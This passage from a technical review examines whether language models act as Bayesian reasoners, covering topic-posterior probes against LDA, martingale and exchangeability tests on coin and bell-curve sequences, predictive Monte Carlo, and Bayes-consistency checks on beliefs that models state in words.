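Zhang and colleagues began with a case where LDA's assumptions hold exactly. They invented five topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next word and a small version of BERT to fill in missing words. They trained probes on 1,000 new documents and tested them on another 1,000. The target this time was the topic mixture that had actually generated each document.

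For comparison, they fitted LDA to the same data and trained a "word embedder", which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the surrounding words and learns these vectors together with the probe. The table shows how often each method identified a document's largest topic. A higher α means documents mix their topics more evenly, which makes the largest one harder to identify.

| Method | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
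|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| Word embedder | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| Fitted LDA | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |

The word embedder beat the transformer at every setting. It had the advantage of learning its vectors from the topic targets, so the comparison doesn't show that the transformer is worse at inference. But it does show that a probe can score well even when the language model does no inference, because the probe can do the inference itself.

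In the recipe example, "heat" doubles the odds of a recipe and "flask" divides them by eight. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, these changes are +1 and −3, which add up to −2, or odds of one to four. This is the earlier posterior of 0.2. A linear probe can add up such scores from word vectors, and the softmax turns the total into probabilities. This is exactly Bayes' rule for documents of equal length with one topic each, and an apparently good approximation for documents that mix topics.

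The fitted LDA model was also an imperfect standard. At α = 1, its squared error was 0.045, compared with 0.027 for the word embedder. An ideal Bayesian observer who knew the five topics would have the lowest possible average squared error, so the fitted model evidently did worse than that observer, even on data that met its assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues ran a control because the probe itself, rather than the transformer, might have learned the topics. They generated five datasets from five different sets of topics, trained a transformer on each, and probed every transformer for the topics of every dataset. If a transformer only gave each word a distinctive vector, a new probe should work about as well on unfamiliar topics as on familiar ones. The probes did well only on topics from the transformer's own training data, though the contrast was weaker for BERT.

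This is good evidence against arbitrary word vectors, but it doesn't exclude word vectors arranged by topic. Training might place words from the same topic close together, which would help a probe for those topics and make other topics harder to distinguish. The best probe provides better evidence that the transformer combined information across words. It used only the vector at the last position, so the transformer itself must have gathered the evidence from earlier words there.

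### Newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles

On natural text, Zhang and colleagues got their best results by averaging the vectors of all the tokens, so the same argument doesn't apply. They used 20 Newsgroups, about 18,000 informal posts, and WikiText-103, over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia articles. They fitted LDA to each collection with 20 topics and again with 100, and counted how often the probe's largest topic for a document matched LDA's.

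| Language model | 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 20 Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 62.4% | 43.1% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama 2-Chat (7 billion) | 62.9% | 43.2% | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| BERT (110 million) | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
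| Untrained GPT-2 | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

With 20 topics, the best probes identified LDA's largest topic for 62.9% of documents in 20 Newsgroups and 88.5% in WikiText-103. Random guessing would give 5%, but probes on a GPT-2 with random weights reached 27.3% and 58.1%. This is likely because even a random network gives different words different vectors. The average of these vectors encodes, in scrambled form, how often each word occurs, and LDA's posterior depends only on those counts.

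Compared with this baseline, training GPT-2 added 34 percentage points on 20 Newsgroups and 29 on WikiText-103. Even these gains may not come from a posterior, because training tends to give related words similar vectors. A probe that has learned to predict a topic from "butter" can then predict it from "margarine" too.

Two more baselines would have helped: a probe on plain word counts, and one on the trained model's word vectors before any layer has processed them. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about authorship, includes both kinds and a check using shuffled labels. Word counts should be an especially strong baseline when LDA supplies the target, because they are LDA's only input.

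The probes also did equally well on earlier and later layers, and their score on 20 Newsgroups was only 1.2 points higher for Llama 2 than for the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a fiftieth as many weights. If the probes were decoding a belief that the network refines layer by layer, one might expect later layers and larger models to give better scores. But the choice of target may have limited the scores. When LDA's posterior is broad, the largest topic in a random draw from it often differs from the largest topic in the posterior mean, and no probe can predict the draw.

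Zhang and colleagues tested the WikiText-103 probes on only 60 articles. Each article changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, and a score near 88% has a standard error of about four points. The differences between trained models on this collection, including the reported advantage of GPT-2 over BERT, are therefore too small to interpret. The gap between trained and untrained networks is much larger than the standard error.

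At about 700,000 token positions in 20 Newsgroups, the researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, with whether the probe had found the right topic. After they adjusted for position and document, perplexity was 0.15 lower where the probe was right, from a baseline of 4.65. The relationship is statistically clear but small, and it may not mean that topic information helps GPT-2 predict words, since words typical of a topic could make both the topic and the next word easier to predict. The researchers didn't steer the decoded topic to see whether GPT-2's predictions changed.

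### Agreement and disagreement with the proxy

A proxy target lets the investigator name a variable in advance, get a number for every document, and compare trained networks with untrained ones. It also yields a prediction that can fail, unlike the claim that every language model is Bayesian about whole documents.

LDA's posterior is a function of word counts, so a program that only counts words could in principle match it perfectly. High agreement with LDA therefore can't show that a language model has inferred anything beyond what those counts contain.

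Disagreement with LDA is ambiguous too, because LDA may be the one that is wrong. In "Unlike a recipe, this procedure needs no butter", LDA would count "recipe" and "butter" as evidence of cooking. A language model that correctly took account of "unlike" and "no" would lower the probe's score.

There is evidence that LDA identifies topics less well than language models do on one of these collections, 20 Newsgroups. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (Li, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to train topic models. Li and colleagues prompted a small language model for a one-word label for each document, then trained the topic model to reproduce the resulting word probabilities instead of the document's word counts. They measured purity, which is high when the documents assigned to a topic mostly come from the same newsgroup. LDA scored 0.30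 and the best conventional alternative 0.42, while the topic models trained with language models scored between 0.50 and 0.58. These results suggest that some of the probe's apparent errors on this collection were LDA's, although a newsgroup label isn't a posterior. Li and colleagues describe the language model's word probabilities as an implicit posterior predictive, an interpretation they adopt from earlier work without testing it.

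The score also depends on which topic model the investigator picks. Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, probed LSTMs for the topic mixtures that two other models, TDLM and TopicRNN, inferred from the text so far. On the same Associated Press articles, the same LSTM's activations explained 62% of the variation in TDLM's mixtures but only 23% of the variation in TopicRNN's. For an untrained LSTM, the figures were 13% and 2%. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding a topic model to an LSTM of similar size generally didn't improve its predictions. They concluded that the LSTM already had some topic information and didn't need the exact mixture.

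Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LDA's topics are "unlikely to match" the ones a language model uses internally. Blei and colleagues were similarly cautious about LDA itself and made "no epistemological claims" for its topics beyond their usefulness in representing word probabilities.

Even a better topic model would not show whether the language model updates by Bayes' rule, because *Deep de Finetti* defines one target per document, based on all of its words. To test updating, an investigator would need to compute the topic model's posterior after each word and check whether the belief decoded from the language model changes by the same amount when a word like "flask" appears. Zheng and colleagues recomputed their targets as each text went on, but they scored the overall match, not the size of each change.

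### Word counts without stored topics

A network can also predict topical text well without storing any topics. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed artificial documents that each have one topic, drawn from a fixed set of D topics over K words. A predictor can learn all D topics and infer which one is present, or it can estimate the word probabilities afresh from each document:

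P(next word is w) = (number of times w has appeared + 1) / (number of words so far + K)

With a vocabulary of 64 words, a word that has appeared 9 times in 36 words gets a probability of 10/100, or 0.10. This rule is Bayesian too, but its latent variable is a list of word probabilities instead of the identity of a familiar topic.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on 128-word documents from this 64-word vocabulary. With 32 topics, the transformers matched the predictor that knows the topics, and with 8,192 they matched the one that estimates word probabilities from scratch. The transformers rely on stored topics once the number of training words exceeds roughly the vocabulary size times the number of topics, which is about 2,000 in the first case and 520,000 in the second. A probe like the one in *Deep de Finetti* could succeed on either network, because the word counts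 determine the posterior over topics even if the network doesn't compute it.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), two of whom had worked on *Deep de Finetti*, returned to artificial data in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, where they could calculate the correct posterior. They also checked whether their probes were relying on a stored copy of the input. In one experiment, a transformer read numbers drawn from a bell curve with unknown mean and spread. A probe on the vector at the tenth position recovered the mean and spread of the first ten numbers well and the tenth number perfectly, but the other nine only roughly. The vector therefore held the kind of summary that Bayesian inference requires, without a full record of the sequence.

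More recent work on natural text replaces word counts with the language model's own activations. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) applies LDA to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the autoencoder's training objective from an LDA-like model of activation vectors. Topics found this way may be closer to the language model's own categories, which Zhang and colleagues had hoped to find with an unsupervised method. But they would make a poor independent check on a probe of the same network, because the target and the probe's input would come from the same activations and could agree even if the network had no posterior over topics.

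## Consistency tests on a model's own predictions

When a language model disagrees with LDA, the error may be in LDA's estimate. Consistency tests avoid this problem because they need no outside estimate of the posterior. They check only whether the model's predictions are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian reasoner's must be. Falck and colleagues developed tests of this kind for repeated draws from a fixed source, such as tosses of one coin.

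### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A forecaster that gives a probability to each next observation also gives one to every whole sequence, by multiplication. The forecaster treats the sequence as exchangeable if

P(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = P(z_σ(1), z_σ(2), …, z_σ(n))

for every length n and every reordering σ. With coin tosses, for example, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as tails-heads-heads.

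De Finetti's theorem states that an endless sequence is exchangeable exactly when its probabilities have the form

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

for some distribution π. Here θ is a hidden quantity that stays the same for the whole sequence, π is its prior, and the observations are independent given θ. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads. Dividing the formula for n + 1 observations by the formula for n gives the next prediction:

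P(zₙ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(zₙ₊₁ | θ) π(θ | z₁, …, zₙ) dθ

If a forecaster's predictions are exchangeable, they match the posterior predictive of a Bayesian reasoner who is uncertain about some parameter θ, even if nobody built θ into the forecaster.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding one red ball and one blue ball. The orders red-blue and blue-red are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But the two balls never have the same colour, and no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws can rule out both red-red and blue-blue.

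### The martingale property

Nobody can check every reordering of every sequence. Falck and colleagues test a weaker requirement that follows from exchangeability, the martingale property:

P(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k

After ten tosses of a coin, the forecast for the hundredth toss should be the same as the forecast for the eleventh. A language model predicts one step at a time, so the investigator has to let it generate the tosses in between, repeat this many times, and average the final predictions. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change the forecast.

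Suppose a forecaster starts with a uniform prior over θ, a coin's probability of heads. After h heads in n tosses, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after a single head. An imagined next toss comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The forecaster passes the test because the expected updated forecast, 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, equals the current forecast.

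Another forecaster does the same calculation but then squares the odds. After one head, odds of two to one become four to one, a probability of 0.80. A second head would raise this to 0.90 and a tail would lower it to 0.50. The average is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82. This forecaster fails because it gives heads a probability of 0.82 on the toss after next but 0.80 on the next toss, although it has no new information.

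| Forecaster | After H | After H, H | After H, T | Average after one imagined toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Squared odds | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.820 |
| Always one half | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Old tosses halved | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes too, so passing doesn't show that a model learns from data. The investigator has to check separately that the forecasts respond to evidence.

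The forecaster in the last row of the table passes the martingale test without being exchangeable. It starts as if it had already seen one head and one tail, and it halves its existing counts before adding each new toss, so recent tosses matter more. It gives heads a probability of 0.375 after heads-tails and 0.625 after tails-heads, but its average forecast never moves. Gupta and colleagues found that a milder form of this discounting fits language models well, in some cases almost perfectly, on sequences of 100 tosses in which the coin's probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Discounting is reasonable for a coin that might change, and by itself it wouldn't make a model fail the test.

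A model can fail this test even if its probabilities are consistent with one another. The odds-squaring forecaster, for example, assigns consistent probabilities to whole sequences, in which streaks tend to reinforce themselves. But those probabilities don't describe tosses of a single unchanging coin. The test is therefore informative only when the data are exchangeable and the model's information supports treating them that way.

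### The data and the statistics

Falck and colleagues met this condition by generating the data themselves and stating in the prompt that the observations were independent draws from one distribution. They used three kinds of data:

- Coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a 1.
- Numbers from a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1, rounded to one decimal place.
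- Synthetic clinical records, written as text, that state whether each patient had a fever and whether the diagnosis was positive. Half the patients had a fever. The diagnosis was positive for 70% of those patients and 30% of the rest.

In the clinical test, the researchers grouped the diagnoses by whether the patient had a fever and treated each group as tosses of a separate coin.

For the coins and bell curves, they showed the model n observations, with n equal to 20, 50 or 100, and had it generate a continuation, or path, of n/2 or 2n more. They collected 200 paths per setting. On each set of paths they computed two statistics that the martingale property requires to be zero on average:

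T₁ = (average of g(z) over the first half of the path) − (average of g(z) over the second half)

T₂ = average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ

T₁ detects drift. For coins, g(z) is just z, so T₁ compares the proportion of 1s early and late in the path. For bell curves, the researchers also used g(z) = z², which responds to changes in spread. T₂ checks whether a value is more strongly related to its immediate neighbour than to one further along. For coins, it shows whether a 1 is especially likely right after another 1.

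The third statistic, T₃, measures uncertainty about θ. The researchers estimated θ separately from each path, for example as the proportion of 1s, and took the interquartile range of the estimates. If path length grows in proportion to n, this range should shrink roughly as 1/√n.

The researchers also ran a real Bayesian forecaster through the same procedure 300 times, which gave the range of results to expect from chance. The choice of prior matters little here, because all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same posterior after a moderate number of observations. In one setting, replacing the uniform prior with a heavily skewed one changed the ranges by only about 0.0001.

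A trained network can't be expected to satisfy the property exactly, so Falck and colleagues argue that deviations are acceptable if they are small compared with 1/n, roughly the size of the posterior variance. Larger deviations would make it impossible to estimate that variance from the paths.

### Results by model

The tests covered the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, a small and a large version of GPT-3, and GPT-3.5. They also covered GPT-4, but in fewer settings.

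When the models generated paths of only 25 coin tosses, most of them stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster. With 50 observed tosses, the main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside that range when the probability of a 1 was 0.3 or 0.5. The small GPT-3 also did badly, as expected of a model known to be poor at learning from examples in its prompt. Deviations became more frequent when the paths grew from 25 tosses to 100. When Llama 2 and Mistral observed 100 tosses and generated 1,000 more, their paths deviated even further and drifted steadily towards 1.

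The models did worse on bell-curve data. When the mean was −1 and the models generated 50 numbers after 100 observed ones, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. The models often appeared to satisfy it on short paths when the mean was 0.

For a mean of −1, GPT-3.5 passed the drift and correlation checks, so its predictions were consistent from one step to the next, but they had the wrong distribution. The numbers it generated had a variance of 0.711. A Bayesian forecaster that knows the true variance is 1 must generate numbers with a variance of at least 1, because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise.

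In the clinical test, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian range. Of the three tests, this one was the closest to ordinary language, though the records were still form-like and the prompt stated that the records were independent.

The researchers tested uncertainty about θ with fair coins and short paths, the one setting in which the models they compared roughly satisfied the martingale property. Uncertainty in the large GPT-3 and Mistral came closest to shrinking at the Bayesian rate, while in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. No single prior explains both of GPT-3.5's results. A strong prior near the correct answer could explain the overconfidence, but it would also keep uncertainty small after many tosses, when GPT-3.5's was too large.

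Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right about the exact hypothesis, but several of these models came close to Bayesian predictions over short distances on the coin data, which was the simplest.

### Newer models

These models are now several generations old. No one appears to have published a repeat of the path tests on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Later studies have mostly scored single predictions, which take much less compute to collect than long continuations.

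*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. It showed each model up to 100 coin tosses and recorded the model's probability of heads after each one. The probabilities usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins of different bias. But the smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The odds-squaring forecaster also moves too far. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, it gives heads a probability of 0.895, while the uniform prior gives 0.745.

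Errors like these would probably cause drift on generated paths as well. A model that overestimates the proportion of heads will generate too many heads, which will then raise its forecast further. A model that stays too close to one half will drift towards it for the same reason. Samanta and colleagues didn't generate such paths, so this remains a prediction.

They also found that the smaller models could give noticeably different forecasts depending on whether the tosses were given together in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation. Part of the error therefore comes from how the tosses are presented.

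### Small errors on long paths

Falck and colleagues raise one defence of the Bayesian view, which is that a long path gives a model many chances to go wrong. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.01, that chance is 22% for 25 steps, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. For this reason, they limited their main tests to fairly short paths and removed outlying paths.

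Accumulated errors explain why long paths do worse than short ones, but not why the longest paths moved consistently towards 1. Random errors would largely cancel in an average over many paths, so this drift requires a systematic bias.

A small bias causes little drift if the model weighs all tosses equally. Suppose a forecaster always sets the probability of heads one percentage point above the proportion of heads so far. After 100 real tosses and 1,000 generated ones, that proportion would rise by only 0.01 × ln(1,100/100), or 2.4 percentage points, because each new toss changes it less than the one before. A forecaster that discounts old tosses can drift much faster. If its memory covers about 50 tosses, the same bias could produce a rise of about 20 points. Discounting of the kind that Gupta and colleagues observed could therefore turn a slight preference for one symbol into a large drift.

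Path length doesn't explain the remaining failures. GPT-4 deviated after only 25 generated tosses. Most models failed on 50 numbers from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little.

### Training for chat

Falck and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, may disturb a model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models in their tests and generally did worst. The comparison between the large GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is the most informative, because the two are otherwise similar.

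The evidence for GPT-4 is less clear. The test requires that a model can't tell observed data from data it generated, but the interface to GPT-4 labelled the two differently. The researchers worked around this by moving each generated value into the user's message before asking for the next. Later work found that presentation affects forecasts, so this workaround may have introduced error.

Chat training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 had none and still failed on long coin paths and on bell curves, where GPT-3.5 did best. Fine-tuning the small GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences and, separately, on 5,000 sequences of clinical records brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, though it still failed some of the checks.

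### Averages over orderings

The most developed defence comes from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models aren't exactly exchangeable and ask instead how much this costs in predictive accuracy. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(b‖q), the average number of extra bits per observation that a forecaster q pays when the Bayesian forecast b is correct. If q_g is the model's forecast when the examples come in order g, and q̄ is the average of its forecasts over orders, then

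average over g of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

where J, which is never negative, is the cost of relying on a single order.

For example, the forecaster that halves the weight of old tosses gives heads a probability of 0.375 after heads-tails and 0.625 after tails-heads. These average to 0.5, the Bayesian forecast from a uniform prior. Either order alone has an excess loss of about 0.047 bits, all of which is J. After two heads, the forecaster gives 0.875, while the Bayesian forecast is 0.75. Averaging over orders doesn't correct this error because two heads have only one order.

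Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on coin tosses, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' forecasts. With 256 observed tosses, the smaller model's log loss was 0.020 bits per toss higher than that of Bayesian forecasts, and the larger model's was 0.011 bits higher. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Both were chat models, so chat training doesn't prevent forecasts that are nearly as good as Bayesian ones.

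A small loss in bits can accompany a large error in the posterior. The smaller model's forecast probability of heads was off by about four percentage points on average. That error is larger than the standard deviation of the Bayesian posterior for the coin after 256 tosses, which is at most about three points.

Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a forecaster that repeats the observed frequencies. After four examples with four possible outcomes, the smaller model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than the observed frequencies were, mainly because raw frequencies give zero probability to anything that hasn't appeared yet. Any forecaster that hedges after a few examples would have this advantage. The difference was small and changed sign when the researchers instead used a rule that adds one to every count. That rule is itself Bayesian,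 with a uniform prior, so the comparison couldn't have ruled out that the models have a posterior either.

Their explanation of order effects is more convincing. Transformers receive information about each token's position, and when the researchers trained small transformers without it, order effects fell nearly to the limit of numerical precision. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position count at each example cut the variance due to order by a factor of about 21, though it made the predictions slightly worse.

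How much input order affects a model's loss also depends on the task. When Qwen answered questions using sets of 3 to 60 evidence passages, averaging its predictions over different orders of the passages lowered its loss by 0.104 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For Llama 3.1, the reduction was only 0.0098 nats per token.

The models that failed the martingale tests still fail when results are averaged over orderings. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data before generating each path, so their drift and correlation results already include this averaging. The odds-squaring forecaster is an example of how this can happen. It uses only the numbers of heads and tails, so it gives the same forecast for every order, but it still drifts from 0.80 to 0.82.

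Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, eliminated order effects in small transformers built to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method, chooses each option with the posterior probability that it is the best. At least in the simplest version of the task, the choice probabilities should depend only on how often each option was tried and its total reward, not on the order of the trials.

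The researchers redesigned some of the networks so that the order of past choices had no effect. They then replaced the recorded rewards with different numbers that had about the same average for each option. An ideal Bayesian would have ignored the change, but the networks' choices shifted systematically. The redesigned network that could generate its own continuations also failed every martingale test. This failure is harder to interpret because the network had learned to predict the reward of the best option. When it chose an option, it would generate rewards as if that option were the best, which could push even an ideal learner's forecasts upwards.

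Another of Chen and colleagues' networks, GDPT, doesn't have this problem. It learned to continue records of Thompson sampling, and with normally distributed payoffs its decisions were about as good as Thompson sampling's. It still failed all but two of its martingale tests. With 5,000 continuations per test, even tiny deviations become statistically significant, so the very small p-values don't measure how large the deviations were. The results do show that a network can make near-optimal decisions without exact Bayesian consistency.

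Chlon and colleagues have therefore shown that a model can predict nearly as well as a Bayesian reasoner on average, which is useful to know, but not that the model has a posterior.

### One prediction, many posteriors

As the food-science example showed, a single prediction can't identify a posterior, however accurate it is. The probability of heads on the next toss is the posterior mean of θ, and many different posteriors have the same mean.

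| Posterior over θ | P(next toss is heads) | P(next two tosses are heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, after 1 head | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Uniform prior, after 199 heads and 99 tails | 0.667 | 0.445 |
| 2/3 on a two-headed coin, 1/3 on a two-tailed coin | 0.667 | 0.667 |

These posteriors range from one that puts nearly all its probability near θ = 2/3 to one that puts none there. Although they give the same forecast for the next toss, their forecasts for the next two tosses differ. In general, the probability that the next k tosses are all heads is the posterior average of θᵏ, and the averages for every k together determine the posterior. Whole paths can therefore identify a posterior, as Falck and colleagues observed. *BayesBench* used only single predictions of the next toss, so Samanta and colleagues could compare only the posterior mean with its correct value.

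A regression example from Aswadi and colleagues shows how different two such posteriors can look. The task is to predict y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise and the weights w₁ and w₂ are unknown. The only observation is y = 1 for the inputs (1, 1), which suggests that the weights add up to about 1.

A reasoner with a bell-curve prior ends up with a posterior that has a single broad peak centred on weights of (0.5, 0.5). A reasoner with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts extra probability on weights of zero, favours explanations in which one input has most of the weight. Its posterior has a different shape but, by symmetry, the same mean.

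The next inputs are (1, −1), so the prediction depends on w₁ − w₂. Both reasoners give an average prediction of zero, but the first considers values near zero the most likely, while the second expects a value clearly above or below zero. Comparing only the average predictions would miss this difference. Comparing the full distributions of y would reveal it here, but wouldn't help with a coin, because the probability of heads already gives the full distribution for the next toss.

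### Predictive Monte Carlo

Predictive Monte Carlo samples whole sequences from a model to estimate the posterior that its predictions imply. Statisticians developed it for other forecasters, and Aswadi and colleagues applied it to small transformers they trained on artificial tasks. The investigator gives the model a prompt, has it generate a long continuation, and computes the latent quantity from the completed sequence, such as the proportion of heads for a coin. After many repetitions, a histogram of the results approximates the model's implicit posterior. If the prompt is empty, the histogram approximates the implicit prior.

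In the simplest experiment, the transformer had learned from sequences of 0s and 1s, with each sequence's probability of a 1 drawn from a uniform prior. The researchers gave it 32 symbols, five of them 1s, and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 symbols each. The histogram closely matched the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.18. The histogram from an empty prompt closely matched the uniform prior.

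The researchers then used the method to find out which prior a network had learned. They drew a fixed list of weights from a bell curve and trained transformers on regression problems that used those weights, so a network could learn either the list or the curve. With eight entries on the list, the implicit prior matched the list, as did the implicit posterior for prompts like those in training. With longer lists, the posterior moved towards the one based on the bell curve. In a similar experiment on sequences drawn from 12 possible symbols, the histograms showed this transition, but a comparison of next-symbol predictions on the same short prompts did not.

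The method also produced one unexplained result. When the list had eight entries and the regression network received a prompt based on weights that weren't among them, the implicit posterior matched neither the list nor the bell curve. The network may have had an unusual posterior for such prompts, or the histogram may not have been a posterior at all.

The second possibility arises because the method depends on the model's long-run behaviour. If predictions are exchangeable, the proportion of heads settles to a limit on each path, and the distribution of these limits is the posterior. The martingale property is enough to make the predictions settle, and statisticians have proposed weaker conditions that allow some drift. Aswadi and colleagues didn't verify any of these conditions for their networks. They note that attempts to verify one of the weaker conditions for TabPFN, a transformer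 that predicts from tables of data, have been inconclusive because they require so much computation.

Even a model with the martingale property can have a strange implicit posterior. If the forecaster that halves the weight of old tosses keeps generating a path, the path eventually becomes all heads or all tails. After one observed head, a histogram of long paths would have 75% of them at θ = 1 and 25% at θ = 0. Shorter paths would give a different histogram. Since language models also seem to discount old tosses, the posterior recovered from one could depend heavily on the length of the generated paths.

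### Ordinary text

Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know whether predictive Monte Carlo transfers to large language models. Even in the easiest case, coin tosses in a prompt, the drift that Falck and colleagues found would distort the histogram, and ordinary text poses further problems.

The words in prose aren't exchangeable, so the martingale property in this form doesn't apply to them. A good model of English should forecast the next word differently from the one after it, so failing the test on prose would be a sign of good prediction. After "add the", for example, the next word is likely to be a noun, and the word after that is much less likely to be one.

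Markov exchangeability is a version of exchangeability for sequences in which order matters to a limited degree. The probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol. Aswadi and colleagues used it for transformers trained on Markov chains with ten symbols, where the latent quantity is a table of 100 transition probabilities. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would have 2.5 billion entries and would still account for only one preceding token.

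Ordinary text also lacks a formula for the latent quantity. The proportion of heads estimates a coin's bias, but no similar calculation gives the register of a finished document or its speaker's mood. An investigator could instead have the model complete an ambiguous opening 1,000 times and use a classifier to count the recipes. If 667 completions were recipes, the model's implied probability of a recipe would be about 2/3. This estimate depends on the classifier, and documents that change kind partway through would make the count less precise.

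Like the whole document, the kind of document is a property of the finished text, so its probabilities would obey Bayes' rule automatically, even for an untrained network. For coins, exchangeability adds a further constraint, because it requires that earlier tosses don't help predict the next one once θ is known. In a recipe, however, most of the earlier words still help predict the next one even when we know the text is a recipe. Researchers have also applied the martingale property to beliefs that models state in words, where the forecast is about a named question instead of the next token.

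## Whether stated and decoded beliefs obey Bayes' rule

An investigator can ask a language model for the probability of a specific proposition (for example, that a negotiation will end in a deal). The proposition then takes the place of the latent variable. It doesn't matter that prose isn't exchangeable, because the question stays the same however the text continues.

### A check that needs no correct answer

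Suppose a model puts the probability of a deal at 30%. It also says that the buyer will make a concession with probability 0.8 if there is going to be a deal and 0.2 if there isn't. The ratio of these likelihoods is 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds after a concession should therefore be 30/70 × 4 = 1.71, which is a probability of 63%.

If the model answers 80% instead, its probabilities are inconsistent, whatever the facts of the negotiation. Its prior and likelihoods imply a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for a concession followed by a deal, and 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for a concession of any kind. With a posterior of 80%, the probability of a concession followed by a deal would be 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.30, not 0.24.

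The contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong. A prior of 50% would have led to a posterior of 80%, so the model may have ignored its prior when it updated. It may also have misstated a likelihood. As with the martingale tests, a model that always answers 50% would pass this test.

### Beliefs stated in words

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ran this check on six models. The models predicted how conversations would end, and judged whether actions in short stories were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. For each case the researchers asked for a prior, two likelihoods and a posterior, either as percentages or as the number of times out of ten the model would call the proposition true. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior from the first three numbers, then took the root-mean-square difference between it and the stated posterior.

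| Model | Error, asked for a percentage | Error, asked for times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 0.307 | 0.419 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.293 | 0.279 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.257 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.498 |

Two numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 would differ by 0.408 on this measure. Five of the six models had larger errors than that on the second form of the question. Phi-4's error doubled from the first form to the second, although both forms concern the same belief. Atwell and colleagues found that model size had little effect.

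Some of the error probably comes from the likelihoods, which are hard to state precisely. If the concession had probabilities of 4% and 1%, the ratio would still be 4. A model that rounded the 1% up to 2% would halve the ratio, and the required posterior would fall from 63% to 46%. In the cultural task, the evidence is the country where the behaviour takes place, so one likelihood is the probability of that country given that the behaviour is acceptable, which few people could estimate well either.

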